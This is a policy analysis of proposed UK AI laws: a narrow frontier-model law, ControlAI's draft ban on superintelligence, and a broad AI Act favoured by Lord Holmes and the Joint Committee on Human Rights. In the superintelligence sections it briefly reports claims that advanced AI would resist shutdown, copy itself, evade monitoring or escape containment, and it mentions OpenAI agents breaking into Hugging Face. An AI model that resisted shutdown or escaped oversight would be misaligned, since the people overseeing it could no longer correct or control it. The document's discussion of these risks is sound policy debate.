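| Before release | No compulsory safety evidence | A duty to justify safety claims, and to do so again after a material change |
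| Before release | Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Stronger safeguards in advance, backed by a power to prohibit release |
| After release | No compulsory incident reporting | A duty to report incidents and near misses |
| After release | No power to restrict or halt a system | A power to suspend services, alongside the power to delay or prohibit deployment |
| After release | Unclear liability and routes to redress | Defined responsibility along the supply chain, and remedies for people harmed |

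The controls on training and internal use go furthest beyond the 2024 plans. Companies use new models internally before they sell them, including to help build the next ones, and AISI's directors were worried about this when they wrote to Burnham. A duty to hand over a model shortly before release would come too late if something went wrong at this stage. The committee therefore wants safeguards during development, including containment, which means keeping a model inside the computer systems where its developer is testing it.

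The power to obtain access is the part closest to the short bill. It would replace an arrangement that depends on the companies and sometimes on Washington. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to give AISI new models before release, then dropped the request.

Open-weight models pose a separate problem because nobody can reverse their release. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and run the model. A regulator can order a company to suspend a service that runs on the company's own computers, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Any decision to stop an open-weight model therefore has to come before release. The Blair Institute was less concerned about this in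 2024. It thought open release had done more good than harm so far, and wanted strong evidence before anyone restricted it.

### What the committee heard and what it concluded

Much of the evidence came from a hearing on 13 October. The committee heard first from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then from representatives of those two companies, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally from AISI and government officials, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* reported that the MPs had planned to ask the companies whether they would accept compulsory independent testing and a duty to report serious incidents, including deceptive behaviour by AI systems.

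The former employees described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial reasons for staff to keep quiet. The companies said they would not release unsafe models. But according to SCL, the MPs also heard that each company applies its own safety threshold and judges whether it has met it, and that independent evaluators have no guaranteed access. Byrne said afterwards that officials had admitted the government still had not decided how or when to act.

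This is solid evidence about the present arrangements. Nobody disputes that AISI lacks a legal right to see a model, or that a company can set its own threshold and then assess itself against it. These main facts don't depend on believing either the people who resigned over safety, who are likely to judge their old employers harshly, or the companies, which have an obvious interest in sounding responsible.

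The recommendations are judgements that the hearing could not prove. Evidence that the voluntary system has gaps doesn't show that a British regulator could fill them, especially by pausing training in another country. Testimony also can't establish how much risk is acceptable. The committee recognises this and says that ministers, who answer to Parliament, must decide. The government would then set the limits, which is a real change from the 2024 plan to bind companies to their own commitments.

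The committee calculated that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, using the OECD's estimates of how much AI could raise productivity. It also claims that safety law would increase public trust and so speed up adoption. That is plausible, but the £400 billion is an estimate of the benefits of AI and doesn't measure how much a safety law would contribute to them.

The report also supports a narrow law only in part. The committee asks for five approaches at once, including digital rights for individuals, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention. Most of the ten gaps concern the duties of powerful developers, but the full programme is much broader than the manifesto promise.

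Burnham announced four guardrails twelve days after the report, but they cover only part of it. The version from 10 Downing Street includes no legal right of access to models, no state power to pause training or prohibit a release, and nothing on liability or whistleblowers. The government had already rejected a related idea in September, telling reporters that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (LBC, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*, 2026). Burnham puts the search for an international agreement first, but the committee says it must not delay safeguards at home.

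### Which companies, and for how long?

A law that covers only a handful of companies needs a rule for identifying them. The most common proposal is to count the floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic, used to train a model. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations, and President Biden's 2023 executive order used 10^26, ten times as many. California's SB 1047, a frontier AI bill that was awaiting the governor's decision in September 2024, also included a training cost of $100 million in its threshold.

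The Tony Blair Institute discussed all three numbers and did not want any of them in a British Act. Training costs may fall, so a fixed spending threshold could miss capable models that are cheaper to build. Somebody could also train a small model for a dangerous task and stay below any size limit. And as computing gets cheaper, a threshold set at a fixed number of operations will start to cover ordinary firms.

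Later events supported this caution for a different reason. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 within weeks, and Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. A British Act that had copied either number to align with the United States would have lost that alignment within months.

A definition based on capability would be closer to what people worry about, such as whether a model can hack into a bank. But a regulator has to test a model to learn what it can do, and providing access for testing is one of the law's purposes. So the Act would need a cruder measure to decide which models to test.

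The Institute proposed combining several imperfect measures, such as computing power and cost, and letting officials update them. The committee would have the authorities designate high-risk systems and would require a new assessment whenever a system's capabilities, safeguards or use changed materially. These reassessments would address models that become more dangerous after training, which no training threshold can do.

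Leaving the threshold to later rules means MPs would vote on the bill without knowing exactly whom it covered. Parliament can normally only accept or reject such rules, not amend them. A minister who disliked the law could set the threshold so high that no company met it, or never set one. That worry is reasonable after more than two years of delay. Parliament could reduce the risk by writing a deadline for the first threshold into the Act.

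With that addition, the definition problem looks manageable. Today's leading developers are easy to name. It is harder to write a rule that will still cover the right ones in five years, but that is a better argument for updating the rule regularly than for having no law.

A narrow scope might also suit the companies it covers. OpenAI called in September 2026 for mandatory safety rules aimed at the largest developers. Rich companies can afford expensive independent testing more easily than their smaller rivals can, as TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* pointed out. Amodei has since proposed legislation with risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. Supporters of a narrow law can reply that smaller firms would be exempt, but a firm close to the threshold would face a large new cost just as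 it began to compete with the leaders. The companies' support makes a bill easier to pass but isn't evidence of how strict the bill would be.

### Harms from ordinary uses

The other main objection is that a frontier law would do little for most people whom AI already harms. Someone who loses a benefit because of a faulty automated decision gains nothing from a rule that requires developers to test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* emphasises such harms, including threats to privacy, the lack of ways to challenge automated decisions, and the greater risks for minority communities. Breese describes legislators as caught between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with damage that has already happened.

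The human rights committee complains that British law puts responsibility on the users of AI and too little on its designers, which is very close to Ritchie's argument. The two sides disagree about how many designers the law should cover, and for which harms.

Ritchie replies that model-level rules would add to the existing system and leave its regulators in place. His scheme would also cover some everyday harms, since a chatbot that sexualises its conversations with children is a faulty product that millions of people may use. But the scheme wouldn't help the benefits claimant if the fault lay in how a department used an ordinary system, or in a model nowhere near the frontier.

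The Tony Blair Institute would leave those cases to existing regulators, with more money and new powers where they need them. This division of labour is coherent, but it depends on the government strengthening those regulators as well as passing a law on frontier developers, and ministers have not yet passed that law.

The best practical argument for keeping the bill narrow is that every dispute it has to settle gives the groups involved a chance to hold it up, as happened after Kyle widened his bill to include copyright. Supporters of a wider law fairly reply that Parliament seldom returns quickly to a subject it has just legislated on, so the people told to wait for a second bill might wait a long time.

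## The case for prohibiting superintelligence

Supporters of a narrow frontier law would let companies keep building more capable models, with a regulator able to step in. ControlAI, the campaign group that drafted the main British proposal for a ban, wants Parliament to prohibit superintelligence in advance. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, took ControlAI's bill to the Commons in September 2026, and the government refused to back it the same day.

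### Why a ban

ControlAI objects to superintelligence, which, according to its *Campaign Statement*, "would compromise national and global security". It regards specialised systems, which do a limited job, as useful and mostly harmless. In the statement, the group asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful systems. In December 2025 Andrea Miotti, the group's chief executive, went further in comments published by California Insider. He said Britain could prohibit superintelligence and restrict its precursors, meaning the resources and abilities that lead to it, while leaving many benign specialised applications alone.

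Sobel argued for a ban in *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, which PoliticsHome published in July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. He wrote that a superintelligent system built with anything like today's methods would resist shutdown, improve itself and copy itself, and that nobody would control it. On this view, no country could use such a system as a weapon, because it would threaten the country that built it as much as any other.

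Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, compares the danger to nuclear war in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some of the scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. Browne argues that nobody can offer a similar calculation for superintelligence, and that leading AI scientists say they see no way to control it.

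This is a good argument for making developers prove that such a system would be safe. It doesn't show that disaster is likely, and Sobel's claim that nobody will control the system goes beyond the evidence. AISI's directors told Burnham only that they had no reliable evidence that existing safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable models. Ministers have been more guarded. In January 2026 they told peers that people still disagreed about what superintelligence is and whether anyone could achieve it, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). A week later, in an exchange published by Parallel Parliament (2026), Lord Leong, a government whip, said that some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030.

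Some of the people ControlAI's supporters rely on want a temporary ban. Sobel quotes Geoffrey Irving, until recently AISI's chief scientist, as saying that the best plan is not to build superintelligent AI yet. In 2025, Browne signed a call to prohibit it until scientists agree that it can be built safely and the public consents. ControlAI's draft bill contains no such conditions, so Parliament would have to pass another Act to lift the ban.

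### From a regulator to a ban

ControlAI's earlier proposal looked much more like a narrow frontier law. Its short 2025 brief, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, called for turning AISI into an independent regulator that would issue three kinds of licence. Developers would need the first to train a model with more than 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Data centres and cloud companies would need the second if their computers could perform more than 10^17 operations a second. Businesses building applications on a licensed model would need the third, which they would get automatically unless they made the model significantly more capable.

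The brief already included a ban on superintelligence, but only as one of four prohibitions that the regulator would enforce. The others covered systems that improve other AI systems, systems that escape their designated environment, and systems whose developers cannot make a convincing safety case. A system counted as superintelligent if it surpassed "human intelligence in general tasks".

Within about a year, prohibition had become the main demand. On 8 January 2026, in a debate recorded by Parallel Parliament, a peer asked the government to stop anyone developing superintelligence in Britain and to champion an international agreement against it. Three weeks later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer who thanked ControlAI for its support, opened a Lords debate on an international moratorium. ControlAI then wrote a full bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. Its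 *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes the bill as a first step towards an international agreement.

That bill drops the licences and no longer names AISI. The Home Secretary would hold the powers and could delegate enforcement to a public authority, which might be AISI. The change fits the argument that superintelligence is a security threat. ControlAI also replaced a numerical threshold, which a company can check before training begins, with a description of what the finished system could do.

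### What the draft bill would do

Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech for a new law. He told the Commons, "No company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control" (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). A bill introduced this way needs only a title and a summary, so the detail comes from the 42-clause draft that ControlAI has posted, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*.

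ControlAI defines a superintelligent system as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". Those authorities are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

This definition is based on what a system can do, regardless of its developer's intentions. It would ban a system with these abilities even if the system always followed instructions. It would allow a system that outperformed every human scientist but could not defeat the authorities, although ControlAI's 2025 brief would have banned such a system.

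It would be a crime to intentionally deploy or operate such a system, or to work to develop one, either on purpose or with reckless disregard for the risk. Developers could not use good intentions or compliance with a voluntary safety code as a defence. Individuals could go to prison for life, and companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of their worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The court would normally have to order the destruction of the model. The offences would bind the Crown, so the army and the intelligence agencies would not be exempt.

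Most of the draft deals with precursors, which ControlAI divides into resources, skills and "accelerants".

| Precursor | What it covers | What the law would require |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power designed for AI, plus anything ministers add | Designated suppliers record who gets it, how much and for what purpose; every supplier reports suspected offences |
| Skills | The ability to hack into systems, obtain money, manipulate people into serious harm, or develop weapons and other dangerous technology, all with little human direction | Developers take precautions that ministers prescribe, such as filtering training data and not rewarding these abilities |
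| Accelerants | Automated AI research, plus anything ministers add | Nobody intentionally pursues them, on pain of the same penalties as for building superintelligence |

Inspectors could enter business premises and test a model without the developer watching. The Home Secretary could suspend an activity that risked contributing to superintelligence. The minister could also issue an emergency direction, lasting up to six months at a time, when a listed skill approached a dangerous level, even if the company had broken no rule.

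The government would have to seek a worldwide ban and hold a ministerial meeting about it in each half of the year. It would also have to plan for a superintelligent system appearing anywhere in the world, and rehearse those plans every six months.

The draft still needs work. The provision that sets the fine for ignoring the prescribed precautions mistakenly cites a subsection about the minister's duty to review them. More seriously, the criminal offences would take effect three months after the bill became law, but ministers would have six months to set up the scheme that protects people who report accidents. The bill also sets no deadline for ministers to prescribe the precautions. A committee of MPs could fix all of this without changing the bill's purpose.

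### The letter and the second reading

The government rejected a ban before most of the lobbying took place. On 8 September it said that a ban was not the "right approach", but that it was exploring targeted action on national-security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). This was slightly more receptive than its position in December 2025, when a DSIT spokesperson responded to ControlAI's campaign by saying that existing rules applied to AI.

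On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham anyway. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) reported that they included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They ranged from John McDonnell on the Labour left to the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith. They asked Burnham to support Sobel's bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement, starting with "a coalition of the willing". BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI*, summarising a Guardian report, said that ministers still thought the approach wrong but were exploring future interventions.

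More parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's general statement than signed this letter. The statement is a call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI and does not mention a prohibition, so signing it does not indicate support for Sobel's bill.

The Commons was due to give the bill its second reading on Friday 13 November. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) listed four other private members' bills ahead of it, on housing, cancer, coastal health and gambling. The housing bill was first on the list but did not progress. ABC Money's *Second-home planning bill stalls at second reading* (2026) reported that it had supporters in three parties and that its sponsor blamed ministers for blocking it.

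It is unclear whether MPs reached Sobel's bill. Once the time for debate runs out, a bill can get its second reading only if no MP objects, and the government opposed this one. Parallel Parliament notes that bills like his rarely progress without a high place on the agenda or unanimous consent. His bill was not among those at the top of UK Parliament's agenda for 27 November.

Burnham's statement three days later gave the letter's signatories part of what they wanted. He wants his G20 compact to rest on the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to the text published by 10 Downing Street. A system that could defeat the army and the police would break that principle. But in proposing his guardrails he assumes that companies will keep developing more capable models, and he did not propose banning any model.

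### Recognising a banned system before it exists

A law against superintelligence has to work before anyone builds it. If ControlAI is right about the danger, a prosecution afterwards would be useless.

No laboratory test can show whether a model could overcome the British state. Evaluators can measure parts of the problem, such as whether a model can break into a protected network or avoid monitoring, but they would have to guess how those abilities would combine against soldiers, spies and police officers. Two competent experts could therefore disagree, from the same results, about whether the model was legal.

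The definition may also cover too much. An ability counts as a listed skill only if it works with little human direction, but the definition of superintelligence has no such requirement. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* did include one, describing systems that can "autonomously compromise national security". Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported Burnham's statement that attackers had used AI tools in the November cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. A prosecutor could argue that a model capable of disabling a department renders part of the government ineffective. The developer would reply that a criminal using a tool differs from a system overpowering the state, and that interrupted benefit payments are not serious damage to national security. The developer would probably win, since British courts tend to read unclear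 criminal offences narrowly, but developers should not have to risk a life sentence to learn what the offence covers.

The drafters reply that prosecutors need not prove that a superintelligent system exists, only that a company set out to build one or was reckless about it. The draft presumes a substantial risk whenever a company's work has materially improved one of the listed skills. The prosecution would still have to show that the company ignored the risk, or carried on when a reasonable developer would have stopped. Criminal law treats dangerous driving in much the same way, since a driver can be convicted without causing a crash.

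That makes the ban usable, but it leaves the difficulty of deciding which improvements are "material". An improvement is material if an expert would call it a meaningful increase in the skill. Ministers could set test scores that count as evidence of this, but not as conclusive proof. In practice, those scores would probably determine where the ban began, and the definition of superintelligence would mainly serve to justify them.

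American supporters of a ban have kept a compute threshold in their bill. The bill, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would ban AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause work on any system trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new federal department has written safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The threshold is a crude guide to danger, but a company can apply it without predicting what its model will be able to do.

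### How far the precursor rules reach

Computing power is the closest AI equivalent to enriched uranium, which nuclear inspectors can weigh. The draft's rules on computing power look workable because large suppliers already know who their customers are. AI skills are harder to separate from ordinary usefulness.

Programming is the clearest case, because a model that gets better at finding software faults to repair also gets better at finding faults to exploit. Ministers would have to write rules for abilities that are harmless in themselves but likely to improve a banned skill, and these would probably include coding. Miotti's assurance that specialised applications would be left alone may hold for a system that reads medical scans, but it is less convincing for the general-purpose assistants that frontier developers sell.

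The prohibition would also hinder defensive hacking. A British company that trained a model to break into its clients' networks, so that the clients could fix the weaknesses, would be deliberately improving a listed skill. ControlAI counts that as helping to develop superintelligence, even if the company's intentions are good.

The draft does limit the precautions, which must be proportionate to the risk of each company's work. Ministers would have to explain to Parliament which threats the precautions address and why they restrict no more than necessary, and review that explanation every six months. These checks could keep the rules reasonable, but they depend on ministers using their wide discretion well.

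The ban on automated AI research is more precise, and it would have the largest immediate effect. It covers systems that do a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy", such as choosing hypotheses, generating training data and designing chips. Burnham warned about this process in November, and companies are already moving towards it. For anyone who shares AISI's worry that AI capabilities may advance faster than the ability to control them, automated research is a more sensible target than superintelligence itself, because people can observe it now.

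The draft also has a gap in its rule on autonomous research, which exempts research that a person has specified or approved before each material stage. ControlAI specifies elsewhere in the draft that "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement doesn't count when deciding whether a system has a listed skill independently, but it left that wording out of the research rule. A laboratory could therefore have an employee approve each of an AI system's research plans after a quick glance and argue that it had stayed within the law.

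### A ban in one country

If superintelligence is a danger to every country, as Sobel says, a system built in California would threaten Britain as much as one built in London. A UK ban would therefore reduce the risk only to the extent that British work contributes to it, unless other countries followed.

Britain's contribution is not trivial, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The draft would apply whenever a substantial part of the technical or organisational work took place in the United Kingdom, even if the computers were elsewhere. But work done wholly abroad would be legal, so a company could avoid the ban by moving the relevant teams.

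Sobel accepts that his bill may not deliver an international agreement on its own, but says it would force the government to face the threat. Browne wants Britain to ban superintelligence development at home first and then gather a coalition of states. He thinks all governments could in principle agree, because none gains from a technology that nobody can control.

That depends on governments believing it, and a government that expects its own laboratories to keep control of superintelligence, or fears that a rival will build it first, will see an advantage in continuing. On 22 September, eleven days after the letter to Burnham, Donald Trump told the United Nations that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", according to Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie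 Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the Sanders bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

A law can require ministers to seek a treaty but can't make other countries sign one. Under the draft, a reluctant Home Secretary could comply by hosting two meetings a year and publishing a report. The only governments ControlAI names for mandatory talks are Britain's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Talks with China would be optional, which is odd because a worldwide ban could hardly succeed without it.

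Other campaigners have started with the treaty instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries halt dangerous advances together until AI development can go ahead without catastrophic risk. It addresses the international problem directly and, unlike ControlAI's draft, sets out when the halt should end. Britain could argue for such a treaty without a domestic ban. A ban would make the argument more credible, since Britain would have accepted the restriction itself, but there is little evidence that this would persuade the countries that matter most. Other governments have copied AISI, but a testing institute, unlike a ban, doesn't require them to give anything up.

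### Regulation without a ban

The main alternative is a regulator with veto power, which the Commons committee that Byrne chairs has proposed. The regulator could stop a project heading towards superintelligence without Parliament having to define the term. It could also act on a model that was not superintelligent but was very good at helping people make biological weapons, which ControlAI's main offence might not cover.

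ControlAI's drafting reflects its objection to this approach. A court deciding whether a developer was reckless would have to disregard precautions intended to manage the risks of superintelligence after it exists, and give credit only for those intended to prevent it. The group fears that a regulator would accept a good enough safety plan and let the work continue. A regulator that judges each model separately might also approve superintelligence without intending to, through a long series of small steps, none of them alarming. It would make each decision under pressure from a company that had already spent billions of dollars.

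These worries about regulators are fair, but they also apply to the draft bill. Ministers would choose the precautions, set the test scores and decide when to suspend work. A government that wanted to protect its AI industry could be lax on all three while leaving the ban formally in place.

Several of ControlAI's proposals would work without the ban, including the register of large computing customers, the inspections, the whistleblower protections and the emergency directions. Supporters of a narrow frontier law could adopt all of these, but their law would lack a clear statement that nobody may build superintelligence, which is the part ControlAI cares about most and ministers have rejected.

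## The case for one law covering all AI

A narrow frontier law and a ban on superintelligence would both apply to a few companies that most people in Britain never deal with directly. People are more likely to come across AI when an employer sorts job applications, a lender assesses a loan, a police force scans faces in the street or a department checks a benefit claim. The software may be cheap, simple and far below any frontier threshold. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, has been trying since 2023 to pass a law covering all these uses. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, asked the government to introduce one.

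### Harms that no regulator owns

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights reports hearing about systems that profile prisoners in ways that fall hardest on Black and minority ethnic people, and others that single out workers for discipline without good reason. In Computer Weekly's *Lords Holmes warns of increasingly urgent need to regulate AI*, Mary Towers of the Trades Union Congress said that AI was already making work more intense and giving workers less control over it.

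Suppose an employer buys software to rank job applicants, and the software marks one woman down because of a bias in its training data. She probably won't know that the employer used it. If she finds out, she can challenge the employer under equality and data protection law, but the employer may not understand how the software ranked her. The developer is best placed to find and fix the fault, but the law does little to make it do so.

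Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* draws on the committee's report to describe gaps in existing law. The Equality Act 2010 does not cover one business supplying another, and the Human Rights Act 1998 binds only public authorities. Strict liability, which makes a producer pay for a defective product without proof of fault, applies to AI only when it is part of a physical product. A developer can also exclude its own liability in its contract with the employer.

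At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, but none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Each can act only within its own remit. Ofcom, the communications regulator, has indicated that discriminatory content online falls outside its remit unless it is criminal.

The regulators gave more mixed evidence. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. Other regulators complained about funding. Holmes himself noted in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* that the equality regulator's budget had been frozen for more than ten years. A new Act could put duties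 on developers whom existing law does not cover, but it would not help a regulator that already has the powers it needs but lacks the money to use them.

### Lord Holmes's bill

Holmes introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill on 22 November 2023, after that month's King's Speech proposed no legislation on AI. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* has nine clauses, the first of which would require ministers to create an AI Authority. The Authority would keep regulators in different sectors aligned and look for gaps between them, according to Computing's *Artificial Intelligence regulation bill introduced in House of Lords*. It would be much closer to a coordinator than to the regulator with veto power that the Commons business committee wants for frontier models.

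The bill would also put principles into law. SCL's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill has first reading in the House of Lords* (2023) lists them as safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest decisions and obtain redress. The Conservative government had already asked regulators to apply much the same principles, but had not put them in a new statute.

Any organisation that develops, deploys or uses AI would have to be open about it, test it thoroughly and comply with existing law. The bill also provides for AI responsible officers, who would answer for their business's use of AI. Developers would have to disclose the data and copyrighted works they used for training, and suppliers would have to label AI products and services.

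Data Protection Report's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2023) described the bill as a framework for more detailed regulations that the government would write later. That would make the law easy to update but would also let ministers decide how strict it is. A frontier law would have the same weakness if ministers set its threshold later.

The bill's scope is also very wide. The Joint Committee on Human Rights counts email spam filters as AI, so a corner shop with one is an organisation that uses AI. Ministers could exempt the shop or give it very few duties. But they would have to make thousands of such judgements sensibly, with little guidance from the bill on how to distinguish a spam filter from a system that decides who receives benefits.

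Holmes first made his case to a Conservative government. At second reading in March 2024, Holmes (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* complained that ministers had given themselves "all the eyes and not the hands to act". Peers skipped the committee stage in April, as they usually do when nobody has proposed an amendment, and the bill reached third reading on 10 May, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*.

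Lord Leong, speaking for Labour, congratulated Holmes that day and told peers there was "consensus about the need for some kind of AI regulation", as recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2024). The bill lapsed when Parliament closed for the general election.

Holmes reintroduced the bill on 4 March 2025, but UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists no later stage. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who supports the idea, wished the bill well but was "pessimistic" about the government adopting it, according to Centre Think Tank's *AI leadership requires legislation*.

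The smooth passage of Holmes's bill through the Lords in 2024 is weak evidence that a broad law would be easy to pass. Peers had little reason to fight over it, because they knew a private member's bill was unlikely to become law and Holmes had left the difficult details to later regulations.

### The argument against waiting

Holmes (2025) wrote in *AI 8 Realities, 8 Billion Reasons to Regulate*, a report on people already affected by AI, that AI often affected people "without us even knowing it was in the mix". By spring 2026 he also had a sharper argument, based on the government's own statements. Ministers planned no AI bill, but in Computer Weekly he listed four subjects on which they had accepted that they needed new Acts: frontier AI, copyright, chatbots, and the AI Growth Lab, their scheme for supervised trials under relaxed rules.

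Ministers have dealt with part of that list through other legislation. They took powers over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act and announced a bill to allow supervised trials across the economy. Holmes is therefore wrong if he means that nothing happens without a general AI Act. But this piecemeal approach has left the two most contentious subjects, frontier AI and copyright, unresolved. The trials bill also shows that ministers will legislate for every sector at once when they want to loosen rules.

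Holmes repeated his case in a Lords debate on 4 June 2026 (Hansard, 2026). He said employers' AI systems were rejecting young applicants who did not know AI was involved and would have little redress if they did. He asked the minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, what happens in a field with no competent regulator, and how the government would keep its approach consistent across the fields that have one.

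Lloyd answered Holmes's question about consistency by saying that it was not always the most important aim, since an energy regulator has to think about cutting carbon emissions and other regulators have different duties. That is a fair objection to treating every sector alike. She did not answer his harder question about who would deal with AI in a field that has no regulator.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute

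The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches how data and AI affect people and society, has provided much of Holmes's supporting material, including polling that shows support for an independent regulator. In the June debate he quoted its description of the government's approach as "chronically insufficient". Its director, Gaia Marcus, warned at the launch of one of his papers that "wait and see" inevitably turns into "whack-a-mole", with ministers responding to each new harm after it appears.

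Michael Birtwistle, the institute's associate director for law and policy, was one of three witnesses at the session recorded in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). According to the transcript, the government had described the frontier bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The committee heard that such a law would do little about systems people were already using, such as ChatGPT, and that ministers had announced no plans for the wider range of current risks in their own International AI Safety Report.

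This criticism is strong against a bill limited to future models, but weaker against the version that the Commons business committee proposed a year later, which would require fresh safety evidence whenever a developer materially changed an existing system. Such a frontier law would cover the leading chatbots. It still wouldn't ensure that a job applicant found out that software had rejected her, because the employer, not the developer, knows that she applied.

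### What the Joint Committee proposed

The Joint Committee on Human Rights took more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions before it reported on 14 September 2026. It wants an Act that applies in every sector but imposes more duties as the risk rises. Matching duties to risk is the proposal's main improvement on Holmes's bill, because a shop that uses a spam filter would have few duties.

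| Type of system or use | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Low-risk systems | Fewer and lighter requirements |
| Systems with significant effects on people | A duty to tell people when and how an organisation is using AI |
| Systems with a high risk of harming human rights | Official approval before anyone supplies or deploys them |
| Subliminal techniques, emotional inference, and improper profiling or use of biometric data | A ban, with the details settled after public consultation |
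| Powerful AI models | Compulsory submission to AISI for testing |
| AI that may be able to escape human control | A ban on development |

Everyone in the supply chain would also have to take reasonable steps to prevent unacceptable harm, with heavier duties for those with more influence over the risk. In the hiring example, the developer might have to test the software for bias and disclose its limits. The employer would have to use it within those limits and tell applicants about it. Developers could no longer leave preventing harm entirely to their customers. According to Mondaq, the committee wants developers to give customers enough information to make their own checks.

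A new statutory body would enforce all this. It would investigate, publish binding codes of practice, punish companies that broke them, and order unsafe systems off the market. Individuals could complain to it and obtain a remedy without paying for a court case, which may be the most useful proposal in the report for the rejected applicant.

Prior approval would be the hardest part to run. AISI tested only about 30 models in its first two and a half years. Its tests are probably much more thorough than a check on recruitment software would be, but employers, police forces and public services use far more than 30 systems. Unless Parliament defined "high risk" narrowly, the new body could face a long backlog that delayed useful products as well as dangerous ones.

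Ministers could carry out one of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' proposals without waiting for a bill. The committee wants them to use existing powers under data protection law to strengthen protection against automated decisions. It says the new rules should make clear that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop'" is not enough. Under them, an official who approves whatever the computer recommends would no longer count as a safeguard.

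The government first responded by pointing to AISI, which a spokesperson called the best-resourced security institute in the world, according to MyJoyOnline's *UK lawmakers demand new law to address AI threat to human rights*. But AISI tests models for dangerous capabilities and does not investigate unfair benefit decisions. The government's two-month deadline for a full response passed without commitments. Campaigners and experts wrote to the Prime Minister and Narayan in protest, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. The formal reply of 20 November offered no new regulator.

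### Would a broad bill take too long?

Supporters of a narrow law worry that a general AI bill would reopen the copyright dispute. Holmes's bill would do so by design, since it includes duties on training data. Centre Think Tank notes that the Lords gave way in the last round, on 11 June 2025, in return for little more than a promised government report. Neither side has an obvious reason to settle faster next time.

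A narrowly drafted bill would still have this problem. Frontier developers train their models on copyrighted work, so peers could argue that a disclosure amendment belonged in a bill about those developers. But a narrow purpose would exclude more amendments than the purpose of Holmes's bill, which is to "make provision for the regulation of artificial intelligence" and so covers almost any proposal about AI.

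Other sectors would bring their own disputes. In the June debate Baroness Antrobus, a Labour peer, argued that AI in warfare needs separate rules. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a crossbencher, wanted common principles for lawyers and everyone else, with adjustments for each sector. Baroness Harding, a Conservative, wanted a commission first, modelled on the Warnock committee on embryology. That committee began work in 1982, and Parliament did not pass an Act on embryology until 1990.

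The worry about delay is well founded, especially after Kyle switched from a short bill to a comprehensive one in 2025. But the short bill had missed its target before the switch. Narrow drafting can reduce the number of arguments in Parliament, but ministers who don't want a bill can still decline to introduce it.

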